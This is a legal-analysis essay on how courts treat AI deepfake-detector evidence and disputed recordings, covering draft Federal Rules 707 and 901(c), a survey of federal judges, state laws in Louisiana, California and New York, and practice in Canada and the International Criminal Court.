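The courts did not decide *Mendones*, *Amyda* or the New York child-protection case based on a detector's score. But two rulings on other AI tools, both described in a memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), suggest how a judge might treat one.

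In March 2025, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert's testimony in *Jackson v. Nuvasive*. The expert had used two programs to assess patents and could not explain how one of them, Derwent, calculated its scores. He understood the other, IPLytics, but had given its factors equal weight without explaining how they related to a patent's value. An examiner who can describe a detector's design, but not why it suits a compressed phone video, is open to the same objection.

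In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute decided in October 2024, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot but could not recall what he had typed. The court entered one prompt into Copilot several times and got a different figure each time. An examiner who uploads a video to a chat model and asks whether it is fake could have the same problems, even though GPT-5 did better than the commercial detectors on political videos. The examiner should at least save the prompt, the model version and every answer, including any that disagree.

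Even the developers of a trained detector usually cannot say exactly why it flagged a particular file. In a 2025 article excerpted in the memo, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney argue that independent testing can make up for this. They borrow a comparison from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Most people would choose an aircraft that has completed 100 safe flights without a guaranteed explanation of its safety over one that has a detailed explanation but has never flown, though they might want to know whether the first had flown in similar weather. Testing measures how often a detector errs on a class of files, but it does not show whether a particular flag came from the face or from a subtitle. The examiner can sometimes find out by cropping out the subtitle and running the detector again.

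### Access to the detector and the cost of answering it

The tenant cannot check the detector's error rate if the vendor will not let her use the detector. Courts have dealt with a similar problem with TrueAllele, a commercial program that interprets mixed DNA samples. New York's highest court upheld its use in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), although the defence had not seen the source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court had ordered access to the code for the defence under a protective order.

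Source code would help the tenant less than running her own files through the detector, because a trained detector's behaviour depends mostly on what it learned from its training files. The judge could order the landlord's examiner to test 100 clips supplied by the tenant, without telling the examiner which are genuine. This test would reveal no trade secrets and could expose a bad detector, though 100 clips are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. If the vendor refuses even that, the judge should count the refusal against the landlord, who chose the tool.

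The landlord can get a percentage from a website for very little money, while the tenant may have to pay an expert to study the file, write a report and testify. Rule 702 gives her some protection by making the landlord prove reliability first, but she may still need an expert to explain to the judge why his proof falls short.

### Draft Rule 707

To save money, the landlord might upload the video to a detector himself and offer the printout as evidence. Rule 702 wouldn't apply, because it covers expert witnesses and he isn't one. He could argue that the printout is admissible under Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces accurate results. A proposed Rule 707, which the advisory committee revised in May 2026, would close this gap.

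As Furman describes it, the draft rule covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. That party would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has a fair opportunity to respond. The rule would not apply to facts a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

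The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That definition should cover a deepfake detector but not a program that calculates a hash. Software that compares sensor noise by a fixed formula is harder to classify.

The accompanying note would help the tenant, because it tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, for instance through research licences. But once an expert had satisfied the judge, the landlord could show the jury the printout without putting the expert on the stand for the tenant to cross-examine. The committee considered requiring an expert at trial as well, but preferred this version. The note suggests warning jurors that machine-generated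 evidence can be wrong. A live witness would be better for a detector score, because someone has to explain what the 86% means.

The version published for comment in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated" evidence and had no presumption that an expert is needed. Of 59 written comments, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that a plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but an AI tool's inferences from those contents do.

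Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described the lawyers who testified in January as sceptical. One of them, Thomas Allman, called the rule premature and said he had found hardly any cases where a party had tried to use a chat model's conclusions without an expert. He had worked for years on a federal rule about lost electronic evidence, which he said "jumped the gun" in 2006 and later needed rewriting. In the transcript, *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and New Rule 707* (2026), Capra replied that police officers who merely pressed the button already introduce facial recognition results. Both may be right, since Allman was talking mainly about generative AI and facial recognition is an older kind of AI. Capra's example is the better guide to detectors, which also sort files into categories and need no skill to operate.

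Other critics objected that the wording would cover ordinary spreadsheets, or that Rule 707 should have its own standards instead of borrowing Rule 702's. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department said it would prefer no Rule 707, because judges can already demand experts. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, warned in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The presumption in favour of an expert partly addresses that concern.

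The revisions were large enough that the committee would have had to publish the rule for comment again. In May it decided to wait and have technology experts and practising lawyers examine the draft at its autumn meeting, together with draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. It wanted their advice on how to define AI and how litigants could prove that a system is reliable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

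### What an expert can defensibly say

The result "the file is 86% fake" establishes only that the file scored 86 on the detector's own scale. It could also be read to mean that software altered 86% of the picture, or that there is an 86% chance of forgery. Zotovic and colleagues object that vendors often present these scores without considering other explanations, such as compression, later processing or natural oddities in the lighting.

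Farid (2026) sets a better example in *Digital Forensic Report*, which examines two phone videos, each under seven seconds long, and gives a separate conclusion for each kind of test. He found the metadata consistent with an original recording but warned that people can edit metadata. There was too little speech to test the voices. He called his motion analysis less mature than the other tests and compared the clips with only ten natural videos. For the face comparison, he gave the scores (0.47 to 0.60), his threshold for a match (0.35) and the score of a more typical match (0.85), and said he had not compared the face with other people's.

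His overall conclusion is harder to defend. He wrote that the evidence supports the videos' authenticity "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", but that phrase has no agreed meaning, and in 2016 the Justice Department told its own examiners to stop using it unless a judge or the law requires it. He gave no error rates. He also dated the recordings to 2021, but the metadata in his appendix includes a creation date of January 3, 2026, the day he received the videos. Exporting a clip from an app could explain the later date, but he didn't discuss the discrepancy in his report, and a competent cross-examiner would ask about it.

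For the Chicago video, suppose the examiner has tested the detector on 400 genuine clips and 400 face swaps. A defensible opinion might read:

> I examined the copy the tenant's lawyer supplied, not the original. A conversion program has re-saved it since it was recorded. Version 4.2 of the detector flagged it at a threshold I had set beforehand. I ran the same version on 400 genuine phone videos and 400 face swaps, all compressed the same way. It flagged 240 of the face swaps and 12 of the genuine videos, so a flag was about 20 times as common among the face swaps. I did not test other kinds of fake. A beauty filter or a different app might also cause a flag. I found no fault in the lip movements, but the picture is too small for that to mean much. I cannot say who made the file or how likely it is to be fake, because that depends on evidence I have not examined.

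This wording is longer than a percentage, and jurors may still hear "20 times as common" as odds of 20 to 1 that the video is fake. Some judges also distrust such ratios when the data behind them are thin. In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal objected to an expert's use of them for shoe prints because the figures on each shoe's frequency were too uncertain. The examiner can partly answer this objection by giving the raw counts, which the tenant's lawyer can question without mathematics.

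The landlord's lawyer will probably still ask, "So is it fake?" Federal rules generally allow an expert in a civil case to give an opinion on the question the jury must decide, but the tests here do not support a yes or no answer. The examiner should repeat what the tests found and say that an original file from the tenant's phone could change the conclusion.

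## Proposed and adopted rules for deepfake claims

When an examiner cannot say whether a recording is fake, the judge must still decide whether to admit it. Federal courts have no rule written for that decision. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted one, Rule 901(c), but has not published it for comment. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the committee chose in 2025 to hold the draft in reserve so that it could act quickly if problems arose.

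### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

The draft, as it stood in May 2026, works in two steps:

1. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". Without that evidence, the judge does not look into the claim.
2. If the opponent presents it, the judge admits the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

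The first step holds the opponent to the sufficiency standard that proponents ordinarily have to meet, so the opponent can pass it even if the judge thinks the item is genuine. In the second step, the proponent has to persuade the judge.

One sentence in Furman's report mistakenly puts the burden of proving authenticity, after the first step, on the "opponent", the person arguing that the item is fake. The draft's text, its explanatory note and the minutes all put that burden on the proponent. Daniel Capra's April memo, in the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), contains the reverse slip, requiring the proponent to raise the challenge.

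According to the note, a proponent cannot pass the second step just by matching one of the examples in Rule 901(b). Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice would therefore not ordinarily be enough.

The draft also covers items that currently need no witness under Rule 902, such as newspapers and official publications. The opponent must give reasonable notice before trial, though the judge can excuse late notice if signs of fakery emerge during the trial.

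The limit to generative AI is harder to defend. If an opponent proves that someone spliced two genuine recordings to invent a confession, the proponent still only has to meet the lower standard, because nobody used generative AI. An opponent with weaker evidence of voice cloning would get more protection from the draft. Capra answers that ordinary fakes are easier to detect, and that a broader rule would unsettle the law on social media evidence, among other things. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor who advised the committee, warned that the broader term "artificial intelligence" would cover security footage that someone had merely sharpened with an AI filter.

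Delfino's objection to a rule about all AI does not apply to Judge Furman's suggestion that the draft might cover every claim of fakery, whatever the tool. That version would not need a definition of generative AI, which would be an advantage because one committee member could not tell what the present definition was meant to cover. It would also suit the people making these claims, who often know that they never said the words in a recording but do not know how someone made it.

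### One telephone call under both rules

In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia, the plaintiff tried to enforce a settlement, relying on a recorded phone call. The defendant denied being the speaker and called the recording a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it.

Capra told the committee that the draft would change that result. But the outcome would depend on what the defendant could offer besides a denial. The table uses the same recording throughout and varies the hypothetical evidence.

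| Evidence against the recording | Evidence for it | Present Rule 901 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant's lawyer calls it a deepfake | A witness recognises the voice | Admitted | Admitted, with no inquiry |
| The phone company has no record of the call, and an expert found signs of a cloned voice | A witness recognises the voice | Admitted | Probably excluded |
| The same | The witness, and an email from the defendant the next day confirming the terms | Admitted | Probably admitted |
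| The same | Nothing; the file came from an unknown sender | Excluded | Excluded |

The present rule and the draft give different results only in the second row, which resembles the earlier loan dispute. Suppose that after hearing the defendant's evidence, the judge puts the chance that the recording is genuine at 40%. If recognising the voice has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, as it did for Anna's brother, it raises that chance only to 44%, which is enough under the present rule but not under the draft.

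In the third row, the plaintiff adds an email. If the defendant was five times as likely to send it after a real conversation as without one, the chance rises to about 80%. The plaintiff would also want to explain the missing phone record, perhaps by showing that the call went through a messaging app.

The table leaves out the most common situation, in which the defendant swears that the call never happened and has no other evidence. Furman thought that a sworn statement might shift the burden fairly easily. Capra replied that the judge would first have to find it sufficient, and that a simple claim of fakery would not be. The draft does not settle whether a sworn denial is enough, although much of its practical effect depends on the answer. Accepting a denial alone would let any party willing to risk perjury make the other side prove authenticity, while requiring more could leave an honest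 person facing an excellent clone unable to shift the burden.

Such a denial could be less risky for a criminal defendant than it might seem, because under Rule 104(d), a defendant who testifies on a preliminary question cannot be cross-examined on other issues in the case as a result.

An opponent who lost at the second step could still argue to the jury that the evidence was a deepfake. Furman compared this to a disputed confession, where the defendant can argue coercion to the jury even after the judge has decided that police did not coerce it.

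### What federal judges reported

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center asked all federal trial judges about deepfake challenges, and 931 (45%) replied. Fifteen said that a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake, 914 said that none had, and two skipped the question. Of the 15, ten had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. The challenges were mostly in civil cases.

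Esquire Solutions reports that of the 15 judges with experience, eight had required an initial showing from the challenger and nine had not. These answers total 17 because, according to the original memo in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules papers, they include two judges who had skipped the first question. The survey software had sent those two to the follow-up questions for experienced judges.

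| Question | Judges with experience | Judges without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Did you, or would you, require an initial showing? | 8 yes, 9 no (includes the two who skipped the first question) | 745 yes (82%), 160 no |
| Should the authenticity rules change? | 5 yes, 10 no | 487 yes (55%), 402 no |

Judges who had dealt with deepfake claims were less keen on a new rule than judges who had not. But fifteen judges are too few to support much of a conclusion, and some of their cases were not the kind the committee had in mind. In one case that the researchers traced, *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik*, the court rejected the challenger's expert report because it was late, and never decided whether the evidence was fake.

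Judges in the survey also described what the challenger should have to show. Of the 679 judges without experience who did so, 42% wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit or a technical finding, 3% wanted an expert, and 3% wanted sworn testimony. Another 35% would have accepted an argument, such as a good-faith reason for suspecting the item.

In the survey, fewer than half of the judges who described a showing would require evidence, as the draft does. Esquire Solutions therefore overstates the agreement when it concludes that federal judges have largely arrived at the draft's threshold on their own. The survey also did not cover the draft's main innovation, the higher standard for the proponent.

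The count of 15 also covers only federal courts, and Furman expects the problem to appear sooner in state courts, for example in family cases.

### Whether to act now

Supporters of a deepfake rule point first to how long rulemaking takes. Even if the committee had published the draft in the summer of 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 1, 2028. Many states copy the federal rules, so a federal delay also delays state rules. Five commenters on draft Rule 707, which does not deal with deepfakes, asked for a deepfake rule anyway. They included Melissa Sims, who was jailed over messages she says she never wrote, and the Innocence Project, which fears that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent suspect at a crime scene.

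Capra also collected recent disputes, including *DeMissie v. Ford*, in which a man suing a Las Vegas casino said that footage of his encounter with its guards contained speech he had never uttered. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The police swore that they could not add material to their recordings, a forensic analyst vouched for the casino's files, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. Capra thinks a clear threshold might have saved some of that effort. The case is an awkward example, though, because the man was seeking a remedy for tampering and already had to prove it by a preponderance of the evidence.

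*United States v. Martinez* better illustrates the weakness of the present law. A defendant in California said that the wiretap recordings in his case might be altered or AI-generated and asked to inspect the equipment. The judge refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings and the defendant could argue his theory to the jury. Capra objects that this lets jurors hear unsupported suggestions of fakery. The draft's note suggests that judges stop lawyers from making such arguments, and cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), where a federal judge set aside a verdict because defence counsel had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis. However, judges can already do this without a new rule.

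Opponents of acting now argue that courts have long dealt with forged signatures and edited photographs, and that submitting a fake is a crime. The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that the draft would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and routinely force prosecutors to hire experts. She expected judges to excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, because judges are reluctant to make the defence reveal its strategy.

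Shapiro also feared that defendants would use the rule to exclude AI-generated images in child exploitation cases. That worry seems misplaced because, as Capra pointed out, prosecutors in those cases offer the images as AI-made, so the images are what the prosecutors say they are.

Her best question was how an opponent could ever pass the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that the evidence need not come from the picture or the sound. The file may have turned up on an unlikely device, or seem out of place among genuine files. Capra's answer is right, but it favours opponents who can get access to the device, which the proponent usually has.

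Ed Cheng, a law professor, makes the more fundamental objection that evidence law needs no special rule for deepfakes. Jurors trust video because fakes used to be rare and hard to make. If anyone can make one, Cheng argues, jurors will lower their estimate of how often videos are genuine and come to trust a video only as far as they trust the witness who presents it. Evidence law generally has no special rule for eyewitnesses either, although jurors also believe them too readily. Capra replies that jurors would be fooled in the meantime, and that they would discount genuine and fake videos alike. In the listening experiments described earlier, growing suspicion made people reject more real speech without catching more fakes, which supports Capra's second point.

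The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring standards like draft Rule 901(c), but the Justice Department told the committee that the draft was not ready. The department has also been surveying administrative law judges, who decide disputes within federal agencies, often involving claimants without lawyers.

On this evidence, the case for publishing the draft is stronger than the case for adopting it. Comments might settle whether a sworn denial is enough and whether the limit to generative AI makes sense, and the committee could still withdraw the rule. One member objected that the public would take publication as a sign that the committee had decided, but the committee had published Rule 707 while still undecided.

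### Weighing the harm if the recording is false

Grossman and Grimm proposed a different second step. Once the opponent shows that a jury could reasonably find AI fabrication, the judge would admit the item only if its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the opponent. The judge would therefore consider both how likely the item is to be false and what the consequences would be if it were.

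The calculation used earlier for standards of proof also applies to admitting recordings. If V is the benefit of admitting a genuine recording and H is the harm of admitting a fake one, the judge should admit the recording when the chance that it is genuine is above H ÷ (V + H). If V and H are equal, the threshold is 50%, as in the draft. It rises to 75% if H is three times V and falls to 25% if H is a third of V.

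Suppose a woman asks for a temporary protection order and plays a voicemail in which her husband threatens to kill her. He says that she cloned his voice. She may be hurt if the judge ignores a genuine threat, while relying on a fake may force the husband out of his home until a full hearing two weeks later. A judge could therefore sensibly act on a recording that is only 40% likely to be genuine. Courts often relax the rules of evidence at such hearings. A court would need much more certainty if the same voicemail were the only evidence in a murder trial.

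Under a flexible threshold, two judges could hear the same evidence and disagree because they value the harms differently. A judge might also misread "prejudicial" and exclude a genuine video of a crime because it does enormous damage to the defendant's case. The test would be safer if it referred to the harm the item would do if it were false. Even then, a decisive recording would be the hardest to admit if the judge concentrated on H and forgot that V rises with it. The committee's fixed standard avoids these problems, and lawyers can more easily advise a client about it.

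### The Boston meeting

The committee scheduled its autumn meeting, with the planned conference of AI experts and trial lawyers, for October 15 in Boston, according to the official notice carried by Govly (2026). The conference was to consider whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary and, if so, how to write them, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers.

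According to the Taiwanese newspaper 台灣大紀元's *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026), OpenAI told the judiciary that day that even further technical progress might not produce a scientific method for the task. IBTimes UK reports that Meta joined OpenAI in warning that deepfakes could cause difficulties for American courts.

That warning supports Capra's view that jurors cannot be expected to spot a good fake, but it also weakens the argument that judges will become better at it with practice, because judges see and hear no better than jurors do. If nobody can tell from the file itself, the judge must assess where it came from and what else supports it, and jurors make that kind of assessment in every trial. The remaining advantage of a judge's ruling is that jurors never hear a recording the judge rejects, so they do not have to disregard it.

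Law360 reports that officials are edging towards shelving the AI rules, but it does not report a vote to do so. The parent committee, which must approve a draft before the public can comment, next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. If the advisory committee asked for publication at its spring 2027 meeting, the rules could take effect on December 1, 2029 at the earliest, based on Furman's timetable.

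### Louisiana, California and New York

States can act before the federal committee does. Louisiana's Act 250, in force since August 1, 2025, amended the state's code of civil procedure to require lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who offers evidence without disclosing that it is false or artificially manipulated can face punishment for contempt of court and professional discipline if the lawyer knew or should have known.

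Ordinary ethics rules already forbid lawyers to offer evidence they know to be false. Louisiana's law also covers lawyers who deliberately avoid asking whether evidence is genuine. If a client brings in a recording like the one in *Burnley*, the lawyer should at least find out who made it, on what device, and whether the original still exists. The law does not require a laboratory test in every case, and a client's plausible story may satisfy a diligent lawyer. The law also does not cover litigants without lawyers, such as the plaintiffs in *Mendones*. It leaves the test for admitting evidence unchanged, so a judge must still decide whether to admit a disputed recording after both lawyers have done their duty.

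In 2025 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 11, which would have required the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to study AI's effect on evidence. The council would also have had to develop any rules that judges needed for assessing claims of AI fabrication by January 1, 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. The council can still write such rules on its own, but it has no statutory deadline.

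In New York, Assembly member Clyde Vanel has sponsored a bill on evidence that AI created or processed. For evidence that AI created, the proponent would have to show that the AI was reliable and accurate in that use, and independent admissible evidence would have to substantially support the item. This would work for an openly artificial item, such as an AI reconstruction of a car crash. It would be much less useful for a deepfake presented as real, because its proponent would deny that AI was involved. The judge would first have to find that AI created the item, and by then it would usually be inadmissible. For now, New York judges have the 4–3 ruling on the Erie County videos, which demands more from the proponent than the federal draft does when the opponent has offered no evidence of fabrication.

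Judges can also get practical help without a change in the law. A short guide for judges from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute suggests asking where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it, and what other evidence supports it. The guide is not binding, but its questions are easy to ask and would have helped in most of the disputes described here.

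| Measure | Status | Effect on a disputed recording |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Federal Rule 901(c) | Not published for comment | Would raise the proponent's burden once the opponent has evidence |
| Louisiana Act 250 | In force since August 2025 | Lawyers must check it; same test for admission |
| California Senate Bill 11 | Vetoed in October 2025 | None |
| New York bill on AI evidence | Proposed | Would apply only if AI created or processed it |
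| Canadian Judicial Council guidelines | Issued in September 2024 | None directly; they concern courts' own use of AI |
| International Criminal Court rules | In force, and older than deepfakes | Judges weigh its value against unfairness |

### Canada

The Canadian Judicial Council, made up of the country's chief justices and associate chief justices, issued *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* in September 2024. Its seven guidelines cover how courts themselves choose and use AI, and include a warning to judges not to hand their decisions over to it. They do not provide a test for admitting disputed evidence, such as a voicemail that may be a deepfake.

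Under a notice updated in May 2024, Canada's Federal Court requires parties to declare AI-generated content in documents prepared for litigation. This rule is of limited use against deepfakes, because a person who passes off a cloned voicemail as genuine is unlikely to declare it. The notice may not even cover the voicemail, since it would be presented as a message left for someone, not as a document prepared for the litigation.

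The Canada Evidence Act is closer to the federal draft's shifting burden. Besides authenticating an electronic document, a party ordinarily has to show the integrity of the system that recorded or stored it. Section 31.3 presumes that integrity in certain situations, such as when the computer was working properly or the opposing party recorded the document, unless there is evidence to the contrary. An opponent therefore needs evidence, not just suspicion, to remove the presumption.

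But the presumption concerns the system, and a properly working phone will store a deepfake as faithfully as a real recording. A Canadian judge in a case like *Burnley* would have to apply the low threshold for authentication, and then decide how much weight to give the recording.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, often using videos that strangers filmed in places investigators cannot reach. It has no jury. Under Article 69(4) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, the judges may rule on the admissibility of evidence by considering its value as proof and any prejudice to a fair trial. This resembles the balancing that Grossman and Grimm recommend.

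The judges also have wide freedom over when to assess reliability. In many trials they have let the parties submit evidence and postponed most questions about its reliability until the judgment, when they can compare it with everything else. This is a sensible way to treat a doubtful video, because later witnesses may confirm the place, the date or the people in it. It would be risky with an American jury, which gives no reasons for its verdict. The court's judges have to explain their findings in writing, so a defendant who appeals can see why they believed a video.

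The International Criminal Court has sometimes set a stricter requirement for admitting recordings. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the trial judges ruled in 2010 that they would require evidence of a recording's originality and integrity before admitting it. The ruling was not about AI, but an anonymous clip copied from social media would have trouble meeting that requirement whether or not it was fake.

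A strict approach could exclude some of the International Criminal Court's most important evidence. In August 2017, its judges issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over the killing of 33 people. The evidence included videos posted on social media that appeared to show him carrying out or ordering executions. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. Al-Werfalli was killed in 2021 before the court could try him, so his lawyers never challenged the videos at trial, and the judges never decided whether the footage could support a conviction.
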